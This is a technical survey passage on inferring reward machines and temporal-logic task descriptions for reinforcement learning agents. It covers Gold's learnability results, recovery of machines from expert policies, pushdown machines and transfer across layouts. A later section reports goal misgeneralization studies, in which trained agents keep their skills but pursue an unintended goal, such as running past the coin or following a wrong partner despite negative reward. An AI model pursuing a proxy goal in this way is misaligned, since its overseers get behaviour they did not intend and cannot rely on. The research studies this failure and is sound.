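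A machine for reaching the office needs one state before success, while a machine for getting coffee and then reaching the office needs two. A search for the smallest machine therefore leaves out the coffee requirement. Suppose a second door now leads straight from cell 1 into the office. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that plans with the inferred machine expects a return of 1 from the new door and $0.9^3\approx0.73$ from the four moves along the corridor. It takes the door, and earns nothing if the task requires coffee.

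An agent that is still learning will use this episode as a counterexample and include the coffee in the next machine it infers. The error does more damage if people treat the machine as finished, for example by training another agent on its rewards or reading it as a statement of what the task requires.

Parac and colleagues describe the same problem as a limitation of Prob-IRM. In their example, the agent can reach the office only after visiting the coffee machine. Prob-IRM, like methods that search for minimal machines, would learn a single transition for the office and omit the coffee. The learned machine gives every observed trace the right outcome, but it also accepts traces that the environment cannot produce. Whether that matters depends on what the machine is for. An agent that will only work in this corridor is better off with the smaller machine, which leads to the same behaviour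 with fewer states to learn about.

Parac and colleagues suggest adding negative examples, which are traces that the candidate machine would accept but that cannot occur. DeepSynth's compliance check does something similar with sequences of $l$ labels. Rejecting "office" without "coffee" would restore coffee as a requirement, but only by assuming that a sequence that cannot occur would earn no reward if it did. If the corridor also passed location A, the same assumption would make A a requirement. Parac and colleagues add that the right $l$ depends on the task, and that a more general solution may need a causal model of how the propositions depend on each other.

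They also remark that noisy sensors may help by accident. Only some errors help. If the office sensor gives a false alarm in cell 2 and the episode continues, the learner has evidence that the office alone isn't enough. If the coffee sensor misses the coffee on a successful walk, the trace contains only "office", which supports the wrong machine.

Synthesis from positive traces tends to err in the other direction, by keeping incidental events. From the trace "coffee, office", with empty labels left out, DeepSynth's default settings give a chain of three states that includes the coffee whether or not the task requires it. The result also depends on the agent's path. If the agent steps back onto the coffee machine before going on, its first trace is "coffee, coffee, office", and the automaton needs only two states, with a loop on the start state for coffee and an arrow to the end state for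 the office. This automaton accepts "office" by itself. The compliance check doesn't rule this out, because it compares fragments from anywhere in the traces and doesn't record that the office never came first. With a larger $l$, the agent has to visit the coffee machine more times before the same thing happens.

### Learning from positive examples alone

The difficulty with positive traces is older than reinforcement learning. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold studied a learner that receives an endless sequence of strings and guesses a language after each one. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the correct language. Gold compared presenting the strings as a text, which contains every string in the language, in any order, and no others, with presenting them through an informant, which gives every possible string and labels each as in the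 language or not.

He proved that no learner can succeed from texts on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The regular languages, which finite automata accept, form such a class. For any learner that can identify every finite language, the proof constructs a text of an infinite language on which the learner fails. The text repeats "office" until the learner guesses the language that contains only "office", which it must eventually do. The text then adds "coffee, office" and repeats both strings until the learner guesses the language of those two. It then adds "coffee, coffee, office", and so on. The complete text presents the infinite language in which any number of coffees precedes the office, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never identifies that language.

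With an informant, the learner can eventually find a correct automaton by listing all automata from smallest to largest and always guessing the first one that agrees with every verdict so far. Each wrong automaton earlier in the list misclassifies some string, and that string eventually arrives with its verdict and rules the automaton out. Only finitely many automata come before the first correct one, so the guesses settle on it.

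This proof justifies searching for the smallest consistent machine, but it doesn't depend on tasks being simple. Any fixed list that contains every automaton would work just as well in the limit, including one that puts "coffee, then office" ahead of "office". The proof does require every string to be labeled eventually. Rewards turn traces into something like an informant, since each trace comes with its outcome. In the corridor, though, "office without coffee" is never labeled, so which machine is learned always depends on the order of the list.

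Gold's negative result also no longer applies if the learner knows a limit on the number of states. With a fixed alphabet, only finitely many languages are then possible, and the learner can identify the true one from a text by always choosing a consistent language that contains no other consistent language. The text eventually rules out every rival that lacks part of the true language, and all the remaining rivals contain the true language. But this rule prefers the language with the fewest strings, whereas preferring the fewest states would select the one-state automaton that accepts every string. DeepSynth's compliance check is a compromise between the two preferences.

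The theorem has long been discussed in linguistics, where it is often taken as the precise form of an argument that children must have innate knowledge of language because they hear so few corrections, although views differ about what it shows (Johnson, 2004). For task inference, it suggests only that if positive examples are the only data, something else has to narrow the choice. Here, the settings and vocabulary that people supply narrow it.

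### The cost of the smallest machine, and the value of questions

Gold proved in *Complexity of Automaton Identification from Given Data* (1978) that finding the smallest consistent automaton is hard even when the data are good enough. One way to see why is to turn a graph-colouring problem into traces. Graph colouring means giving each point one of $k$ colours so that no two linked points share a colour, and no known algorithm does this efficiently in general.

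Each point in the graph gets its own event, which can occur at the start of a trace. Each link gets another event, which leads to success after one of its two points' events and not after the other's. The two points must then lead to different automaton states, because the same event has different outcomes after them. Points without a link between them can share a state. A few more traces force the start, success and failure states to be separate from these. A consistent automaton with $k+3$ states then exists exactly when $k$ colours are enough for the graph, so a fast method for finding small automata would also be a fast method for colouring graphs.

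Much of the difficulty comes from working with whatever traces are available. If many continuations are missing, the solver has to try different ways to fill them in. A learner that can query the missing sequences avoids most of this search, which is why Angluin's L* algorithm needs only polynomially many queries.

In the corridor, however, queries cannot determine whether the task requires coffee, because they only record which sequences the corridor allows. AFRAI-RL, the version of L* by Xu and colleagues, provisionally answers "no" for any sequence of labels and rewards that the agent fails to produce. The agent never produces "office, reward 1" as its first event, but it does produce it after coffee. The table therefore has different answers for the situations before and after coffee, so L* gives them different states and includes coffee as a step in the task. It would include location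 A for the same reason.

### What the environment allows and exploration reaches

This is why the convergence guarantees of JIRP and AFRAI-RL cover only sequences that the environment can produce. Xu and colleagues call a sequence attainable if it fits within an episode and every transition in it has positive probability. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), which allows for noisy rewards, includes a lemma that its algorithm, with episodes of length $m$, explores every attainable trajectory of that length with positive probability.

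A theorem about the limit requires only that a sequence have a probability above zero, but a long sequence can be too unlikely to observe in practice. The inferred machine can therefore be wrong about rare sequences, which more exploration would eventually correct. It can also be wrong about sequences that are impossible in the environment, and only a change to the environment can reveal those mistakes.

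Some ambiguity is harmless in any environment. The same work on stochastic reward machines shows that two machines whose rewards have the same averages lead to the same optimal policy. A learner that only needs to act well can ignore the difference between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a coin toss between 0 and 2. It therefore makes sense to ask which machines the data could never distinguish, and whether an algorithm can find at least one of them.

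### Recovering a machine from a policy

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, answer this question for a learner that watches an expert. The learner sees neither the rewards nor the expert's machine state. It knows how the environment works and which label each state has, and it knows the probability of each action the expert might take in each state after each sequence of labels. Shehab and colleagues call this information the prefix tree policy:

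$$\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a|s,\sigma)=\pi_{\text{Prod}}(a|s,\delta^*(u_0,\sigma)).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sequence of labels so far, $\delta^*(u_0,\sigma)$ is the machine state it leads to, and $\pi_{\text{Prod}}$ is the expert's policy in the product of environment and machine.

Suppose that the expert is in the same cell after two different label sequences and acts differently. Its machine state must be the cause, so the two sequences lead to different states. Each such pair becomes a constraint for a SAT solver, which looks for the smallest machine that satisfies them all. Once it has found the transitions, a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning finds rewards that make the expert's policy optimal. (Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to rewards.)

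The argument requires an expert that maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness. Such an expert takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often, so its behaviour covers every label sequence that the environment allows. An expert that always took the best action would show the learner only a few paths.

Such a learner can at most recover a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that both machines produce the same prefix tree policy in the given environment. In the corridor, an agent in cell 2 must cross cell 3 whether or not it has already been to the coffee machine. The expert acts the same way in both cases, so "office" and "coffee, then office" are policy-equivalent. If the second door is open and closer, an expert in cell 2 that already has coffee has a reason to turn back towards that door, so the two tasks are no longer policy-equivalent.

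How long do the label sequences have to be? Shehab and colleagues prove that a length of

$$|S|\,u_{\max}^2$$

is enough, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of machine states. To see why, run the true machine and a candidate side by side. At every step, the environment state and the two machine states together form one of at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ combinations. A longer sequence must repeat a combination, and cutting out everything between the repetitions leaves a shorter sequence that ends in the same place. If the candidate conflicts with the expert anywhere, it therefore conflicts with the expert on some pair of sequences within that length.

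In practice, much shorter sequences were enough. The third column below applies the formula to the number of machine states in each example:

| Task | Environment states | Length the theorem asks for | Length used | Machines found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol A, B, C, D | 16 | 256 | 6 | 6, all the same apart from the names of states |
| Patrol with a hallway between rooms | 9 | 144 | 9 | the same machine under different names |
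| Stack three blocks in arrangements a, b, c in order | 60 | 540 | 9 | 2, the same apart from names |
| Stack a, then b, without passing through d | 60 | 960 | 8 | more than 1,000 |

The environment with the hallway needs longer sequences, although its grid is smaller, because the agent has to pass through the hallway between rooms. The labels on the shortest route to the third patrol stage are A, hallway, B, hallway, C instead of A, B, C.

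In the last row's task, the agent earns 1 at every step after completing the sequence. If it passes through arrangement d, it earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases, its later actions don't affect its reward, so it moves at random, and its behavior from then on doesn't show whether it succeeded or failed. When Shehab and colleagues limited the solver to three states, it still found a consistent machine, although the true one has four.

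A machine that merges the two final states can explain the expert's choices equally well. With the discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$ in total, so a single reward of 10 on completing the task has the same effect on behaviour. But the merged machine has a single final state where the true task has a success and a dead end, so here too the smallest machine omits something a reader would want to know.

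The results assume exact knowledge of the expert's action probabilities. The early version leaves estimation from a limited number of demonstrations to future research. The published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), adds a continuous-state robotic arm and real data from experiments with mice.

### Recovering the labels as well

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) show that the learner can manage even without the labelling function. Their learner knows only how the expert acts after each sequence of raw states, and has to work out both which states share a label and what the labels do.

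The constraints are much the same. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. The solver now also chooses a label for each environment state, so a candidate consists of a machine and a grouping of the cells. The sufficient length is still $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$, by the same argument about repeated combinations. Policy equivalence still limits what the learner can recover. The groups also have no names, so the solver can establish that four cells play the same part in the task, but a person has to recognise them as a danger zone.

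Shehab and colleagues tested this on a grid of 16 cells in which the agent sometimes slips. In a warehouse task, the expert goes back and forth between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. With histories of up to nine states, the solver found 12 solutions, which differed only in the names of machine states and labels. In all 12, the pickup, the drop-off, the dangerous cells and the remaining cells formed four separate groups. The 36 solutions for the patrol task were also renamings of the true one.

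Using every history of that length takes a lot of memory. For the patrol task, the roughly 414 million pairs of conflicting histories took up almost 25 gigabytes, and Shehab and colleagues gave the solver only a random sample of them. They developed a method that chooses which pairs to check. It begins with short histories, collects many candidate machines that fit them, and looks for pairs of longer histories on which the candidates disagree. The best pair is one that half of the candidates send to the same machine state and the other half to different states. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the half that sends them to the same state is wrong.

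In the patrol task, histories of up to six states left 1,152 candidates, 32 times the final 36. Five perfectly chosen conflicts could reduce them to 36. The method needed more than five, but in its better configuration it reached the correct set by length 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials. A baseline with randomly chosen questions still had 378 candidates on average. The selective method needed about 0.15 gigabytes for its conflicting pairs and took half as long as the exhaustive method.

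The grids are small, the expert is assumed to be optimal, and Shehab and colleagues present the work as a foundation rather than a practical tool. The method also requires knowing how the expert would act after histories the learner chooses. A trained recurrent network can provide this information, though a person may not be able to. But the network would probably not be optimal, in which case the recovered machine would describe a task that the network only approximately performs.

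Both methods can also list every machine that fits the data, which is at least as valuable as returning one. If the list contains 1,000 machines, the reader can see that the data do not determine the task, which would not be apparent if the search had stopped at the first solution.

### Tasks that no finite machine captures

So far, the true task has always been among the candidates, but some tasks cannot be represented by any finite machine. In LetterEnv, a grid world from earlier work on automata with counters, the agent visits a cell marked A. After each visit, the mark changes to B with probability one half. Once the agent has seen B, it must visit C exactly as many times as it saw A.

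A finite machine cannot keep track of this. Suppose it has $N$ states. There are $N+1$ possible counts from 0 to $N$ visits to A, so at least two of them lead to the same state. The machine must treat these two histories alike from then on, although they require different numbers of visits to C.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to reward machines, a memory in which the machine can reach only the most recent item. In LetterEnv, the machine can add an item for each A and remove one for each C, and the task is complete when the stack is empty. In another task, the agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return by the same path, so the machine stores each move on the way in and checks them off in reverse order on the way back.

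The agent's policy must now handle a memory of unlimited size. After 20 moves in the maze, there are $4^{20}$ possible stacks, about a trillion, and a table with an entry for each would be useless. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also train policies that take only the top $k$ items of the stack as input. In the maze, the top item alone determines the next move on the way back, so $k=1$ is enough and the agent has to distinguish only a handful of cases. They state that a restricted policy can be as good as one that uses the whole stack if all situations that look the same from the top $k$ items have the same value and the same best actions.

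In experiments by Varricchione and colleagues, the agent that saw only the top item of its stack learned the treasure task in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells. The agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the 5 by 5 mazes, as did an agent that used counters and ordinary Q-learning. The agent with counters failed in the larger mazes partly because encoding a path with counters took exponentially many operations and the episodes had a time limit. In LetterEnv, however, one of the two agents with counters did about as well as the best agent with a stack. Varricchione and colleagues conclude that the choice between a stack and counters should depend on the task.

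They wrote all of these machines by hand, so the experiments don't show that an agent could infer one. Xu and colleagues prove that when episodes have a maximum length and there are finitely many reward values, some finite machine reproduces any reward that depends on the history of labels. Their construction gives every possible trajectory its own branch. Every set of traces from LetterEnv therefore fits a finite machine that lists the counts up to some maximum, and an agent couldn't tell from traces within the time limit that the real rule is "as many as before".

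The difference appears when the agent needs a higher count. In one of every 32 LetterEnv episodes, the agent sees A more than five times. A finite machine that had learned the counts up to five would be right about 97% of the time and have no basis for handling the rest. A hand-written stack machine has a rule that covers every count. In a delivery task, agents trained on four deliveries with such a machine and a hierarchical learning method eventually completed eight reliably.

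### Objectives without a deadline

Even a correct description of the task may not be enough to learn it with a guarantee. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, studied agents that know their temporal logic formula and have to maximise the probability of satisfying it. They proved that an algorithm can guarantee a policy that is probably close to optimal, after a number of training steps fixed in advance, only for formulas whose truth can always be decided within some fixed number of steps. This includes "reach the goal within ten steps" but not "reach the goal eventually".

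Suppose an agent can wait in one of two rooms, and at each step a trapdoor opens under it with probability $p$. One room's trapdoor leads to the goal and the other's to a dead end, but the agent doesn't know which is which. An agent that keeps waiting in the right room is certain to reach the goal eventually. But if $p$ is one in a billion, an agent that explores for a million steps has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a trapdoor open. However many steps the algorithm allows, $p$ can be so small that the agent probably won't see one open, and so can't tell which room is right.

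A discount factor or a limit on episode length removes the difficulty. With a discount, for example, a reward a billion steps away is worth practically nothing. But both change the objective. An agent with a discount may prefer a quick route that usually works to a slow one that always does, even though the slow one is better under the formula "eventually".

### When the training leaves the goal open

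The two-door problem also arises for a neural network without an automaton. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. In another game, agents trained on levels with few keys and many chests kept collecting keys they did not need when tested on levels where keys were plentiful.

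Inferring a reward machine would not have determined whether the task in CoinRun was to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. In the training levels, "coin" and "end of level" become true at the same step, so a machine that requires the coin and one that requires the end have the same number of states and predict the same rewards. The solver could return either. A person could at least read the returned machine to see which proposition it required, as long as both were in the vocabulary.

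*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a case closer to the Coffee task because it depends on order. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a sequence it didn't know, and it trained alongside an expert that visited them correctly. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, even while receiving negative rewards.

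Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less common in CoinRun when a small share of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where such levels are very rare. Suppose one training map in 10,000 has the second door. An agent that ignores the coffee loses at most one ten-thousandth of its average reward, which is too little for ordinary training to correct reliably, but it loses all its reward on that one map. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use training methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In their grid worlds, these methods preserved the intended goal in cases where training on randomly drawn levels did not. The methods still need at least one map with a second door.

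## Reusing an inferred task in new environments and new tasks

Reuse is one of the main reasons for inferring machines. Parac and colleagues, for example, count easier transfer of policies between related tasks among the advantages of reward machines. But a machine that fits every trace from a building with one door can still mislead an agent in a building with two. How well reuse works depends on what the agent keeps and on what changes around it.

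An agent that has learned the Coffee task has a machine and, in systems such as DeepSynth, a separate network for each machine state. Both may be useful elsewhere. Another approach is to train one policy on many tasks, with the machine as part of its input, and then give it a machine it has never seen. The table shows what one would expect in OfficeWorld when the layout, the task or the set of symbols changes:

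| What the agent keeps | The coffee machine and the office move | The task is now to take mail to the office | Tea now counts as well as coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | Still correct, if it describes the task and not the old layout | Needs a new machine | Needs a new condition, unless the old one covered all drinks |
| A network for each machine state | Needs retraining, unless it learned to find its target in many layouts | The network for reaching the office is reusable | The network for fetching coffee has to learn about tea |
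| One policy that takes a machine as input | Works if training included many layouts | Works if training included similar tasks | Works only if the input relates tea to something familiar |

### One machine for a hundred layouts

The simplest change is to move the objects. In *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2019) generated 100 OfficeWorld grids with the same walls but random positions for the agent and the special locations. Their learner, ISA, is an early version of the rule-learning method described in previous sections. It kept one automaton per task for all 100 grids and played one episode in each grid in turn, up to 20,000 episodes per grid. Each grid had its own tables of Q-values, so only the automaton carried over between layouts.

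For the Coffee task, ISA needed an average of 6.6 traces to reach its final automaton. Each trace comes from a single grid, so at most about seven grids contributed to the automaton, and the agent found nothing in the others that contradicted it. Delivering both coffee and mail took 34.5 traces, and visiting A, B, C and D in order took 32.5, so most grids contributed no traces in those tasks either.

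This is fairly good evidence that an automaton inferred in a few layouts can be correct in many others. But the random placement helped, because the coffee machine is very unlikely to be on the only route to the office in all 100 grids.

ISA's learning curves were similar to those of an agent that had the correct automaton from the start. ISA learned faster when it worked on all three tasks together, because each step in a grid then also updated the Q-values for the other two tasks. Each task still had its own automaton. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show the speed-up as curves and don't quantify it.

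### Conditions that cover many objects

The machines described so far refer to each relevant object individually, which becomes a problem when the number of objects changes. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid with numbered checkpoints of different colours, where one task is to visit every yellow checkpoint and then go to a goal location. With two yellow checkpoints, an ordinary reward machine needs five states, one for each combination of visits (neither, the first, the second, both) and one for success. With $n$ yellow checkpoints it needs $2^n+1$ states, or 65 for six checkpoints.

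Ardon and colleagues therefore allow conditions from first-order logic, which can refer to all objects of a kind or to any one of them. The condition for leaving the initial state becomes

$$\forall X.\ \text{yellow}(X),$$

meaning that the agent has visited every yellow checkpoint. The machine now has three states, however many checkpoints there are.

To evaluate such a condition, the machine keeps a list of the labels observed since it entered its current state. The condition holds once every yellow checkpoint is in the list. A condition such as "any blue checkpoint" depends only on the latest label.

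The agent also needs to know which checkpoints remain, so the policy for the first state receives an extra input for each yellow checkpoint, set to 0 before a visit and 1 after. With six checkpoints, these inputs have 64 possible combinations. The first-order machine is easier to read and infer, but the policy still has to keep track of as much as before.

The rule learner inferred first-order machines much faster than ordinary ones. With two yellow checkpoints, it found the first-order machine in 1.0 second and the ordinary one in 16.3 seconds. In a longer task, the agent had to visit any blue checkpoint, every yellow one and checkpoint 7 before the goal. The learner found the first-order machine for this task in 12.8 seconds but did not find the correct ordinary machine within the one-hour limit.

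Ardon and colleagues learned a machine on a grid with two yellow checkpoints, then transferred it to grids with four and six. They also transferred the policies, one for each machine state, retraining the one for visiting yellow checkpoints and leaving the one for reaching the goal unchanged. This took far fewer training rounds than learning everything from scratch, but again the paper shows the speed-up only in plotted curves.

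The gain was smaller when they retrained both policies, starting from the old ones. It was still clear with four checkpoints but marginal with six. A single policy for the whole machine failed in the new grids. Separate policies therefore helped, especially when someone knew in advance which ones needed retraining.

Ardon and colleagues divide the reward equally among the policies that contributed to it, which may also make the policies easier to transfer. In DeepSynth, each network's training target depends on the network for the next stage, so a change in a late stage affects the earlier ones. DeepSynth's networks could also transfer to a new task, since each belongs to one automaton state, but its experiments did not test this.

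The machine itself was correct in the larger grids, but the original traces could not have guaranteed that. The original grids had two yellow checkpoints, numbered 0 and 1, so "visit every yellow checkpoint" and "visit checkpoints 0 and 1" gave the same rewards. The learner selects the machine with the fewest rules, so it chose the first, which matched the task in the larger grids. If that task had been to visit only checkpoints 0 and 1, the same traces would have produced the same machine, and the agent would have made unnecessary trips to the new checkpoints.

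Some learned conditions still depend on individual objects. In another task, the agent may visit any green checkpoint except number 12. The method learned this exception correctly, but it would not apply in a grid where the checkpoints are numbered differently.

### Policies that take the task as input

With separate policies, a new task usually requires new training. A policy that takes the task as input may avoid this, but the input has to describe the task in a way that works for machines the policy has never seen. State numbers don't do this, because state 2 might mean "has coffee" in one machine and "has visited B" in another.

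In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) solve this with a graph neural network that assigns a vector to each machine state and updates it using the neighbouring states and the labels on the arrows between them. The vector reflects the state's place in the task, including what remains to be done. The policy receives the vector for the current machine state along with features of what the agent sees, so the agent's behaviour can change when the machine moves to another state.

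In 2023 and 2024, Yalcinkaya and colleagues used graph networks to provide automata as input to policies. According to Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, the 2023 work derived its training automata from sequences of events the agent had produced, and the 2024 work created variations of existing tasks. Both varied only the tasks, while the newer system, ATLAS, also varies the environment.

ATLAS uses grid worlds with up to six rooms. The rooms contain keys, balls, squares and doors, and some of the doors are locked. The agent sees only the 5-by-5 area in front of it. A typical task is to go to a ball and then to a red square. Training tasks have between one and five steps, and the agent earns a reward only at the end.

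Only 2.7% of random combinations of a task and a grid were solvable. A combination is impossible if, for example, the task mentions a red door and the grid has none. Longer tasks were solvable less often. In six-room grids with many objects, 31% of one-step tasks were solvable, compared with 0.6% of five-step tasks. A policy trained on random combinations learned to solve almost none of the test problems.

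ATLAS instead concentrates on combinations where the policy's expected return is well below the best it has achieved there. An impossible task never yields a return, so ATLAS soon stops selecting it. One version also modifies promising combinations by adding rooms, moving objects or changing the machine. Both the tasks and the grids become more complex as the policy improves.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested the policies, without further training, on 150 hand-designed problems. When they drew tasks only from objects in the grid, 83.4% of training combinations were solvable, and all the methods, including random sampling, solved about 92% of the test problems. When most combinations were impossible, ATLAS did only slightly worse, but random sampling failed.

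Some of these problems required more than following the machine's arrows. In one, the agent needed keys that weren't in the machine. In another, it had to face a square without unlocking a particular door, because unlocking that door made the task impossible. The agent had to work out these details from its general experience of the grids.

The solve rate on the hand-designed problems fell by about 35% when the training machines could branch into two routes to success. Training took about 4.2 billion steps for the simpler tasks, whereas DeepSynth learned the first room of Montezuma's Revenge in about 300,000 steps. Such long training makes sense only if the policy will perform many tasks.

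Creus Castanyer and colleagues instead give their policy an English instruction for each machine state. The policy still performed well when trained on ten tasks at once. Without the instruction, it performed poorly because it could not identify the active subgoal. With the instructions, the policy also completed a new combination of familiar subgoals without further training.

English instructions are one way to introduce new symbols. "Pick up the blue key" probably has an encoding close to that of "pick up the red key", so a policy that has learned one instruction might respond sensibly to the other. But the policy would still have to recognise a blue key. Creus Castanyer and colleagues claim only that the policy can handle new combinations within the same domain, if the instructions are similar to those from training.

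### Learning symbols from many tasks

The ATLAS experiments use correct labels. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026), the agent receives images and a temporal logic formula, but no labels for which symbols are true in an image. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues train a labelling function and a policy for many tasks from the same experience.

One of their tasks is to visit an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order while avoiding lava:

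$$\neg\text{lava}\ \mathsf U\ (\text{egg}\wedge(\neg\text{lava}\ \mathsf U\ (\text{pickaxe}\wedge(\neg\text{lava}\ \mathsf U\ \text{door})))).$$

Once the agent reaches the egg, a standard procedure rewrites the formula to leave only what remains:

$$\neg\text{lava}\ \mathsf U\ (\text{pickaxe}\wedge(\neg\text{lava}\ \mathsf U\ \text{door})).$$

The remaining formula serves the same purpose as a machine state. At each step, one network predicts the current symbol from the image, and the procedure uses that symbol to update the formula. A graph neural network then encodes the updated formula as a vector for the policy. If the first network misclassifies an apple as the egg, the agent starts looking for the pickaxe too soon.

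The network that predicts symbols learns from rewards through neural reward machines. With a single task, it can confuse interchangeable symbols, such as a pickaxe and a gem that the agent may collect in either order. Pannacci and colleagues trained one shared network on 10,000 formulas. If another formula requires the pickaxe before the gem, confusing the two leads to wrong predictions. They found that this variety gave the network enough information to learn the symbols without the intermediate rewards used in earlier single-task work.

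They pretrained the formula encoder in a toy environment where each action directly produces a symbol. Freezing the encoder afterwards worked best, which they attribute to greater stability while the predicted symbols are still unreliable.

They compared their agent with one that had the true labels and with a method by Kuo, Katz and Barbu from 2020, which also learns without labels. That method assembles a separate network for each formula from smaller networks for its symbols and operators. The tests used a 7-by-7 grid with five kinds of item and FlatWorld, a continuous plane with coloured circles. The layout changed in every episode. The scores are average returns, with 1 for success, −1 for a violation and 0 if neither happens:

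| Environment and tasks | Learned labels | True labels | Kuo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: up to 4 sequences of up to 5 events (as in training) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid: sequences of 15 events | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid: 12 sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.842 |
| Grid with a forbidden item: up to 2 sequences of up to 3 events (as in training) | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
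| Grid with a forbidden item: sequences of 5 events | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| Grid with a forbidden item: 3 sequences | 0.962 | 0.964 | −0.012 |
| FlatWorld: one sequence of up to 3 events (as in training) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| FlatWorld: one sequence of 4 events | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.805 |
| FlatWorld: 2 sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| FlatWorld with a forbidden region: one sequence of up to 2 events (as in training) | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

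In the grid without forbidden items, the agent almost always completed sequences three times as long as any from training. One likely reason is that the formula gets shorter with every completed event, so a long task eventually shrinks to a length the agent saw in training.

The agent struggled with longer tasks when it also had to avoid something. It scored 0.767, which means it succeeded in between 77% and 88% of episodes, depending on how many of the rest ended in a violation. The agent with true labels did no better, so the difficulty lay in the policy rather than the symbols. In FlatWorld, no method learned to avoid the forbidden region, although the predicted symbols were more than 95% accurate.

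All of these tasks use the symbols from training. The results therefore cover new layouts and new tasks, but not new kinds of object.

### Following a machine and having the right one

These policies show that an agent can often follow a new description of a task, but they don't show whether a description inferred in one environment is correct in another. In the experiments with ATLAS and with temporal logic, the machine or formula defines the task, so it can't be wrong. A high score means that the policy usually does what the description requires.

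A policy that follows task descriptions well will also follow an incorrect one. If it receives the machine inferred in the previous section's corridor example, which leaves out the coffee, it will go straight through the second door. If its only reward comes from that machine, the episode will look like a success.

The results from ISA's 100 grids and the extra yellow checkpoints give more direct evidence about whether inferred machines remain correct. Both are encouraging but limited, since ISA's grids all had the same walls and the learner's preference for few rules happened to favour the task with more checkpoints.

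A combined test would infer a machine in one set of layouts and give it, unchanged, to a policy that accepts any machine. The policy would then act in layouts with different objects on the way to the goal and be scored by the environment's own reward. Running the same policy with the true machine would show whether the policy is at fault, because it fails even with the true machine, or the inference is at fault, because the policy fails only with the inferred one.

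The same distinction applies to general-purpose language-model agents that have to work out the goal of an unfamiliar game, as in the 2026 benchmark ARC-AGI-3. An agent can win such a game without producing a task description that others can inspect. It may explain its goal in words, but the explanation could be wrong even if the agent wins, just as an extracted automaton can differ from the network it came from. One could ask the agent to write its hypothesis as a reward machine, which language models can already do from a description of the task. One could then check the machine's predictions against recorded episodes and test whether a second agent can win the game guided only by the machine.
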